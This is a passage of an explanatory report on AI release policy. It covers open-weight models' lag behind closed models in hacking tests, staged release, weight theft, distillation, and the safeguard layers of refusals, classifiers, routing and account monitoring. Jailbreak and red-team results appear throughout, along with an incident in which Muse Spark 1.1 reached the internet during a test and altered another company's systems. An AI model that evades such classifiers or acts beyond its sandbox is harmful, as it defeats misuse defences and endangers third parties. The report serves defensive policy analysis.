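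The researchers received outside feedback from SecureBio, METR (a testing organisation) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They also list several weaknesses in their study. They did not retrain the other open-weight models, which probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. Other weaknesses could mean that the danger is greater than the tests showed. Their training data was fairly small, their scaffolding was simple, and they did not try restoring the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were harmless substitutes for dangerous tasks, chosen so that a computer could mark them, and the researchers did not run an uplift study with people. The study is therefore good evidence about what a capable team could add by retraining in a limited time, but much weaker evidence about what a novice could do in a laboratory.

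### How CAISI tests Chinese models

The leading open-weight models of 2026 have mostly come from Chinese companies. CAISI tests these models after release, while a separate programme covers US models before release. CAISI's first large comparison, in 2025, tested three DeepSeek models and four US models on 19 benchmarks. According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the US models did better in nearly every category, particularly software engineering and cybersecurity. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* adds that the DeepSeek models were far easier to hijack and jailbreak. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, later advanced what open-weight models could do, but NIST still placed it below GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026,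 was about eight months behind the leading models overall.

The centre has described its methods most fully in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It downloaded the model's weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of the developer's published results to check the set-up. For the ability tests, it used versions of the closed US models without their usual filters, so that blocked requests would not lower their scores. It then combined the results using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves and their difficulty. On this measure GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Its hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6 from February 2026.

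The single estimate conceals large differences between tests, as these percentage scores show:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known browser flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Difficult capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
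| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 scores almost as high as the closed models on the science questions, which are public and which every model now answers nearly perfectly. It is far behind on the software-rewriting test, which CAISI wrote and has not published. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished test. Public scores can therefore make an open-weight model look closer to the leading models than it is.

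CAISI's safeguard tests indicate what an attacker could do with little effort. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to build attacks without stating a malicious purpose. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed. It also did not retrain the model to be harmful, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

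### Britain's estimate of four to seven months

In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models on hacking alone. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 separate tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those suited to an expert with more than ten years' experience. It also had the models attack simulated company networks. The main network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

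On the separate tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's range of four to seven months comes from these two kinds of test and is not a statistical margin of error. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

AISI gives less weight to the network result because it rests on only a few simulations. The simulations also have no defenders who respond to an attack, and they don't penalize a model for setting off an alarm. On the other hand, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85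 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap further that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. But it never ran its own code on the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, which the best models did in about 20. An average score across the two tests would hide that Kimi K3 was better at following a planned route through a weak network than at building the most powerful kind of attack.

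The newest comparison, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), concluded that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held" while the ability of downloadable models had risen. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on the first network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show which is better. Each success with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, and the model refused no requests. Neither model could complete the hardest network, which two newer closed models from OpenAI had completed.

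### Why the estimates differ

Other groups have measured the gap with different tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI, and the Lyptus study used 291 hacking tasks. Epoch AI also has a broader index of general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in general ability by counting the days that open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had set earlier.

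| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
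| The Decoder, on the Lyptus study | Hacking | Open models as a group | 5.7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Part of the spread comes from the choice of model. On the same date, Raschka put Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as K3.1 Pro. The choice of test also matters, since models that look equal on public questions can be far apart on unpublished ones. The choice of start and end dates adds further uncertainty. K3.1 Pro followed Mythos 5 by about four months if we count to the day Moonshot released the model, but by about five if we count to the day people could download the weights. The later date is the relevant one for misuse outside the developer's control.

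These figures don't measure the gap an attacker faces, because CAISI switches off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability, while the public has to use them with the filters on. A criminal may therefore get more help from a weaker open-weight model than from a stronger closed one that blocks the request. An attacker could also reduce the gap in ability by retraining the open-weight model. Retraining did little to improve gpt-oss's hacking ability, but newer models may respond differently.

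### How much time a restriction buys

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on how fast models are improving. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task the leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the best closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/4.7) times as long as a model *L* months behind can, which is about 1.8 times as long for a four-month lag and 2.8 times for a seven-month lag. Newer closed models have since beaten that trend, so the true difference may be larger. A steady lag offers no lasting protection, because open-weight models keep advancing at the same pace as closed ones.

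A developer that restricts a dangerous ability in a closed model can expect other developers to publish something similar within months. For example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones in April 2026, and Kimi K3 completed it in July. Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by the end of that month. K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, compared with three times for Mythos Preview, but an attacker with time to retry may not need a reliable tool.

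Defenders have less time than the full lag. Suppose a developer restricts a new model to security teams in January and a downloadable equivalent appears between May and August. If giving the teams access takes a month, and finding the most serious flaws and writing fixes takes another, everyone else has only two to five months to install the fixes. Large technology companies might manage that, but a hospital with old equipment might not.

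Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because open-source developers often publish the corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to shorten the delay between correcting a flaw and delivering the update, as well as find flaws sooner.

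Competition between closed developers can also shorten the head start. About a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and Axios concluded in *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) that the defenders' promised advantage was disappearing faster than expected. A second closed model this capable is a less serious problem than an open-weight one, but each additional company that has such a model must keep its own safeguards working.

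Open-weight models also help some defenders directly. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* replies that a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both can be right, because a company with skilled engineers can start using a new model much faster than most organisations that criminals attack.

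Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match the hacking ability of today's best closed models in 2027, according to Martin. AISI's range also concerns hacking, and AISI cautions against applying its figures to other abilities. In biology, a developer has much less evidence about how long a restriction would last, and measures such as better screening of DNA orders may take longer to put in place than a software update.

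## Choosing how to release a model and protecting its weights

A developer needs more than test results to decide whether to release a model, and to whom. NIST covers that decision in Practices 5.2 and 5.3 of its 2025 draft. For each form of access it plans, the developer estimates the residual risk, meaning the misuse risk that remains with safeguards in place. NIST advises the developer to consider how many people would gain access and how deep that access would be, and to use its own measurements and what it knows about proxy models. A developer that adds a safeguard at this stage should consider repeating the red-teaming, because the earlier tests were run without that safeguard.

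If the residual risk is too high, the developer can add more safeguards, take more time to estimate the risk better, offer the model to fewer people or postpone the release. In Practice 5.3, NIST mentions only modifying or delaying a release. But a developer that never finds an adequate safeguard would have to delay indefinitely, which amounts to cancelling the release.

NIST also suggests leaving a margin of safety between the risk the developer measured and the risk it will accept, because attackers keep learning after a release how to get around safeguards and make the model more useful to them. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more serious or the estimate is less certain. For example, a developer that accepts $10 million of expected harm a year might release a model with a measured fraud risk of $8 million, because fraud is common and well documented. But it might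 require a measured risk below $1 million for a biological danger that it understands poorly. If the weights are published, the margin has to cover everything attackers will learn for as long as they use the model.

NIST doesn't say how large the margin should be, and each developer sets its own tolerance for risk. Two developers could therefore follow the same guidelines, get the same test results and make opposite decisions.

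### Five forms of access

A developer has more choices than keeping a model secret or publishing its weights. Each form of access in the table either admits more people than the one above it or lets users change more of the model.

| Form of access | Who could misuse the model | What the developer can learn and do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees and contractors | It can log every session, but it learns little about how outsiders would behave |
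| Vetted partners | Partners' staff, and anyone who takes over their accounts | It learns from expert users and can end a partner's access |
| General service | Anyone who can open an account | It sees real attempts at misuse and can respond to them |
| Service with fine-tuning | The same people, who can also try to train refusals away | It can check customers' training data and test the customised copies |
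| Published weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | It depends on reports from others and cannot withdraw the model |

Even internal use carries some risk. For the most dangerous models, NIST suggests limiting access to a small group of employees, logging what they do and requiring several of them to be present when anyone uses the model. It also recommends keeping the other safeguards switched on for staff.

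Giving vetted partners a model's weights is riskier than letting them use the model through a service, because the developer must rely on every partner to keep the weights secure. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA language model to researchers who had applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted the files publicly. If Meta had offered the same researchers a service, it could have closed the account of anyone who broke the rules.

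### Offering a service before publishing the weights

NIST suggests that a developer consider offering a model through an API "to understand its impacts before making its weights available". During that period, the developer can still fix safeguards that fail. If it finds a serious danger, it can withdraw the service and keep the weights private.

An example with invented numbers shows what this is worth. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious danger that testing missed. If the danger exists, attackers will cause $100 million of harm a month for as long as they can use the model, and the danger will become obvious after one month. The expected harm is:

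**Expected harm = probability of the danger × monthly harm × months of use**

If the model is a closed service, the developer withdraws it after a month, and the expected harm is 0.05 × $100 million × 1 = $5 million. If the developer has published the weights, attackers keep using them for two years, until better defences make the danger irrelevant. The expected harm is then 0.05 × $100 million × 24 = $120 million.

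A developer that considered only harm would always choose the closed service, so it also has to count benefits. Suppose the service is worth $20 million a month to society while it runs. Published weights are worth more, because people can adapt the model and use it privately. The table shows two-year totals, in millions of dollars, for two estimates of the published weights' value. The last column is for a developer that runs a service for one month and then publishes the weights unless the danger has appeared.

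| | Closed service | Weights published at once | Service for a month, then weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 5 | 120 | 5 |
| Expected benefit if published weights are worth $28 million a month | 457 | 672 | 632 |
| **Benefit minus harm** | **452** | **552** | **627** |
| Expected benefit if published weights are worth $23 million a month | 457 | 552 | 523 |
| **Benefit minus harm** | **452** | **432** | **518** |

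Publishing comes out $100 million ahead of the closed service at the higher estimate of benefits and $20 million behind it at the lower one. The result also depends on the estimate of harm. If the danger would cause $200 million of harm a month instead of $100 million, the closed service comes out $15 million ahead even at the higher estimate of benefits. A developer whose estimate of harm could easily be wrong by a factor of two should not put much trust in the original result.

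The staged release does best in both cases because it gives up only one month of the extra benefits and avoids most of the harm. But this depends on the service revealing the danger. If a month of service reveals only half of such dangers, the expected harm of the staged release rises from $5 million to $62.5 million. That could easily happen, because the service's filters may block the uses that would have exposed the problem, and a careful attacker may avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights. The service also won't show what people could do by retraining the model, so a developer still needs to run a worst-case test, like OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, before publishing the weights.

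The calculation also counts all gains and losses equally, no matter whose they are. But the developer earns the revenue while the victims of an attack bear most of the harm, so a company that considers only its own gains and losses will release too much.

### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, but released it only to vetted partners. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, explains that Anthropic considered the model so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws first. The programme began with nearly 50 partners,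 and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

This closely follows one of NIST's examples of staged release, in which a developer works with cybersecurity professionals to fix bugs before making a model widely available. Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* was more sceptical and compared it with OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation and spam. OpenAI published the full model later that year, and society adjusted to it and to much stronger successors.

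The comparison between Mythos Preview and GPT-2 is a useful reminder that a warning about a product's power is also good advertising for it, but it is weaker as an argument that Anthropic was too cautious. OpenAI was predicting how people might use GPT-2, while Mythos Preview had found specific flaws in real software, which its makers could check. Restricting Mythos Preview could only help temporarily, though, because open-weight models were just months behind.

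Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had said wider access would depend on whether it could build sufficient safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos users. It first offered Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government, and planned a broader trusted-access programme. According to TechSpot, selected biology researchers also received Mythos 5. Fable 5 passes many requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model.

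Fable and Mythos share the same weights but have different residual risks. Fable's risk depends mainly on how well the filters work, while Mythos's depends more on how well Anthropic chooses its users and whether those users protect their accounts. The stakes are high in both cases, since Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes in testing to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows.

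OpenAI also runs Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that places fewer restrictions on security work for users who verify their identity. Checking identities takes less work than choosing partners one by one, so many more defenders can take part, including independent researchers whom a programme for large organisations would miss. But a verified identity is weak evidence of good intentions. Verification helps mainly by making users easier to trace and making it harder for them to regain access after OpenAI bans them.

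### How Meta opened Muse Spark

Meta moved in the other direction, from a restricted service towards published weights. It introduced its Muse Spark model in April 2026 with an API open only to selected partners, which Fortune (2026) considered more restrictive than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said at the time that it hoped to open later versions. On 9 July it made an improved version, described in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, publicly available through an API.

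In August, Meta released the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised those of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It released the Muse Spark 1.2 weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms the version. The release came later than promised, about two months after the announcement and 14 weeks after the public launch of version 1.1.

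The sequence resembles the staged release that NIST recommends, but people's use of version 1.1 is only indirect evidence about version 1.2, as with any proxy model. There was one warning before the weights were released. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the testing company Irregular set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, which let Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet and alter another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August. Nobody had misused the model, but the incident showed that it could do damage outside a test. MacCarthy argued that Meta should test version 1.2 just as rigorously, whether or not it planned to publish the weights.

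Meta writes in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, and that the model met the release thresholds in its own risk framework. It published detailed results in a model card and promised a full evaluation report soon. Outsiders therefore had to wait for the full evidence until after Meta had released the weights, which it could not undo. The delay would matter less for a closed model, because the developer could still act on any criticism. The model has 816 billion weights but can run on two desktop computers. PyTorch describes support for fine-tuning it, and fine-tuning could undo the extra safety training.

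Meta did not publish the weights of its best model, *Muse Wonder* (Meta, 2026), which it introduced three days before releasing Muse Spark Open and offered through its API and its coding product. At the launch, the company did not say whether it would publish them, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had not said in September whether it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 either. Alexandr Wang, who speaks for Meta on AI, later said that the company generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

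This is hard to reconcile with *The Future is for Everyone*, in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejects the idea that concentrating power is the only safe path. Anyone who accepts his view should add another benefit to the worked example, since publishing weights would reduce the danger of a few companies controlling the technology. But Meta's decisions suggest that it does not think this benefit always outweighs the drawbacks. It publishes models a step behind its best, which gives it time to learn from the stronger ones and protects its business.

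### Protecting weights from theft

A developer that keeps a model closed because it is dangerous has to stop people from stealing its weights. Under NIST's third objective, the developer first estimates the risk of theft. It considers who would want the weights and how skilled they are, checks its own security against recognised standards, and may hire specialists to try to break in. It also considers insiders, who might steal the weights themselves or help someone outside.

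The developer then chooses protections that match the risk. One is to limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. A closed model the size of Muse Spark Open, stored at one byte per weight, would take up 816 gigabytes. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. At one megabyte a second, the theft would take more than nine days, giving security staff a much better chance of noticing. The model's answers are short pieces of text, so a service can often run under a limit that would make stealing the weights very slow.

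Such a limit doesn't stop an employee who can copy the weights onto a drive and walk out. NIST therefore recommends giving fewer employees access and using two-party control, under which no one can access the weights alone. In comments to NIST in March 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, asked for more detailed practices on insider threats. Such practices are hard to design because researchers need to work with a model's internals to improve it and make it safer, and each extra approval slows them down.

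NIST recommends developing a model that depends on secrecy only once the developer has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If the developer learns that the risk has grown, it should adjust or halt development until the risk is under control. Waiting until release to secure the weights would leave them exposed during training and testing.

In the worked example, suppose there is a 10% chance that someone steals the closed model's weights at the start and puts them online. If that happens, the developer can't withdraw the model, and attackers have it for the full two years. Including this risk, the expected harm of the closed service rises from $5 million to 0.05 × (0.9 × $100 million + 0.1 × $2,400 million) = $16.5 million. If the thief instead kept the weights secret, fewer people could misuse the model, but defenders might not know they needed to prepare.

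Fable and Mythos run on the same underlying model, so anyone who stole its weights could run it without Fable's filters or the vetting that Mythos users go through.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can copy some of a closed model's abilities without stealing anything from its servers. In distillation, the developer sends many prompts to a strong model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is much like ordinary language-model training, except that the text to predict comes from the stronger model. The new model mostly learns the skills that the prompts covered, and it must already be fairly capable to benefit from difficult examples.

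Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Distillation becomes a misuse problem when another company distils a closed model without permission and then publishes the weights. The original developer's monitoring and account bans don't apply to the new model. If the prompts used for distillation avoided topics that the original refuses to discuss, the new model may not learn those refusals.

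Under NIST's guidelines, distillation through ordinary paid accounts could count as either unauthorised access or unauthorised use. NIST's definition of unauthorised access includes obtaining information without permission that substantially helps someone recreate a model's capabilities, and NIST advises developers to protect against "extraction attacks". It separately classes breaking the terms of service through a legitimate account as unauthorised use. A developer's security staff and the people who monitor its service therefore need to work on distillation together.

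In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so limits on individual accounts would have caught little of the activity. To detect it, a developer would have to notice that thousands of accounts were behaving alike. The figures measure the scale of the alleged copying but not how much it improved the Chinese models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial reason to attribute their progress to copying.

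The allegations led to a dispute over what the US government should do. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied the government for help against large-scale distillation. According to MacCarthy, some officials suggested retaliating with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, and the chip company Nvidia and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association, led a campaign against these restrictions. He agreed that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thought they should still go through safety reviews. Zuckerberg argued that limits on how American developers use training data and distillation could make it harder for them to compete with foreign ones, according to The National CIO Review's *Meta Expands Its Open-Weight AI Push*.

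Developers can also act on their own. TechSpot reports that Anthropic designed Fable 5 to watch for users who try to harvest its answers in bulk. These users are hard to identify accurately, since a company that processes thousands of documents a day may look much like one collecting training data. How a developer releases a model also affects how much others can copy. When only vetted partners could use Mythos Preview, other companies had few chances to collect its answers. Anyone can collect Fable 5's answers on most subjects, but when the filters pass a request about hacking to the older model, the copier gets only that model's answer.

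## Safeguarding and monitoring a closed model

Suppose one of the extortionists from the earlier threat profile opens an account with a closed service and asks the model to write an attack on a flaw in the login software of a company he wants to rob. Some defences act before he gets an answer, and others act days later. NIST lists most of them in Appendix B of its 2025 draft, and Objective 6 of the draft covers what a developer should do once people are using the model. NIST cautions that these measures vary widely in effectiveness and that a developer should have evidence that a measure works before relying on it.

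### Training the model to refuse

The first defence is to train the model's weights so that it refuses harmful requests. The developer collects harmful requests along with harmless ones that look similar. People or another model grade the answers, and training then makes the model more likely to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones helpfully. If the extortionist states his purpose openly, the model will usually refuse. This layer adds almost nothing to the cost of running the service. But the model has learned from a limited set of examples, and it may still answer a harmful request worded unlike any of them.

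Stronger refusal training can also make a model less useful. On coding tasks related to hacking, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Refusals also do not automatically improve as models become more capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5. The standing safety instructions that Anthropic adds to conversations in its own app improved the results.

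### Classifiers that read the conversation

Because refusals are unreliable, developers of the most capable closed models add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system from Anthropic. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not discuss. A language model uses the list to generate many example conversations, and the researchers train the classifiers on them. If a new threat appears, they can revise the list and generate new examples. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. If a disguised request fools the first classifier, the second may still recognise the answer as harmful.

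The researchers tested two versions of the classifiers. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an early version without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. But this version refused too many harmless requests for everyday use. The researchers then tested a more practical version on 10,000 machine-written attacks, of which 86% succeeded without classifiers and 4.4% with them. This version increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of red-teaming therefore tested a stricter system than the one with the low refusal rate. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of the practical kind in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

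Perez and Sharma (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, presented a successor. Its classifiers judge each answer together with the conversation that led to it, because an answer such as "use the second one" is impossible to judge alone. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. The average cost of checking an exchange is then:

**Average cost = cost of the cheap check + share passed on × cost of the expensive check**

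If the first check uses 1 unit of computing, the second uses 50, and the first sends 2% of exchanges to the second, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units per exchange, instead of 50. The researchers also used linear probes, simple formulas applied to numbers that the main model has already computed while processing the text. Their final system used 40 times less computing than a single classifier that read every exchange in full, and it refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. This is a demanding standard for a successful attack, since a real attacker might need an answer to only one dangerous question.

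### Sending the request to a weaker model

When a classifier flags a request, the service can pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing it. At launch, Claude Fable 5's service sent flagged requests, including suspected distillation attempts, to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told the user about the switch. This denies an attacker the stronger model's added capabilities, while a legitimate user flagged by mistake can still get an answer. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also block the request.

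In its description of the cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing attacks on known flaws | Block, until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
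| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing updates, analysing logs | Allow, with occasional mistakes |

The extortionist's request belongs in the second category. A security tester hired by the company might type the same words, so a classifier that sees only the text can't distinguish the two requests.

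Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests it blocks as a precaution. This differs from NIST's margin of safety, which allows for the possibility that a release is riskier than measured beforehand. Widening Anthropic's margin catches more disguised attacks but also interrupts more legitimate work. At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable's classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the earlier system's 0.05% refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers have a much broader scope.

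SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that an automated attacker, which had 400 turns and could retry from an earlier point when blocked, succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple. It also reports that a public bounty programme drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks, each limited to a single task. The Opus 4.8 result suggests that handing requests to an older model has limits, because an extortionist who needs only simple help can attack the weaker model's safeguards instead.

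According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos 5.2 instead.

### How many hours the safeguards last

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers the best outside evidence on how hard these defences are to defeat. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that AISI's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better-protected one for certain malicious requests. Computer Weekly reports that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive model generations. Every system AISI tested was still vulnerable.

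These improvements cover only part of what a model can do. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of AISI's red team described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the progress to companies' spending on particular dangers and saw no sign that more capable models are automatically harder to jailbreak. A developer's strongest result is therefore weak evidence of how its model handles requests outside the category the developer chose to defend.

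More recent results are similar. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team had taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Although no outside tester found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 before its launch, AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing period.

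A committed criminal can easily spare six hours. The delay is useful mainly because it gives the developer time to notice him. Anthropic states this as its aim: it thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it tries to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. If each blocked attempt has a probability *q* of leading to a ban, and the attempts are independent, then after *n* of them:

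**Chance of still having the account = (1 − q)ⁿ**

If each attempt carries a 1% chance of losing the account, an attacker who needs ten attempts has a 90% chance of keeping his, while one who needs 400 has less than a 2% chance. This protection is much weaker if attackers can easily open new accounts or if the developer never links an attacker's attempts.

### From suspicious requests to suspended accounts

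NIST recommends tiered monitoring, in which inexpensive automated checks scan all use and people review the requests those checks flag. Human review is necessary because, when misuse is rare, most flagged requests can be harmless even if the classifier is accurate. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous, and its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous ones while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the rest. It flags 95 dangerous requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged requests are dangerous. Blocking every flagged request would briefly inconvenience some users, but banning everyone who sent one would mostly punish innocent people.

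Reviewers look beyond single requests and can check how an account has behaved over several weeks, whether the user keeps rewording a blocked question, and whether nearly identical prompts come from other accounts. Anthropic says it is working on using signals of an account's trustworthiness to reduce mistaken blocks. In its 2025 plan, Anthropic expected that someone seeking serious help with a weapon would need dozens of requests over weeks or months. It used fast classifiers to block requests immediately and more powerful ones to search past conversations for jailbreaks. The slower search can reveal a plan split into harmless-looking pieces.

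Once reviewers confirm misuse, the developer can suspend the account and repair the safeguard that failed. NIST advises developers to decide in advance who is responsible for each step, and to consider running emergency drills. It also recommends sharing verified incidents with AI incident databases and other developers, because a suspended user can open an account with a competitor, which won't recognise them unless somebody has passed on what to look for.

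### What monitoring has caught

Companies' threat reports show that monitoring has found serious misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic described a hacking campaign by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude's coding tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. After detecting the campaign in September, the company spent about ten days investigating, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the victims. Some of the attacks had succeeded by then, so monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it.

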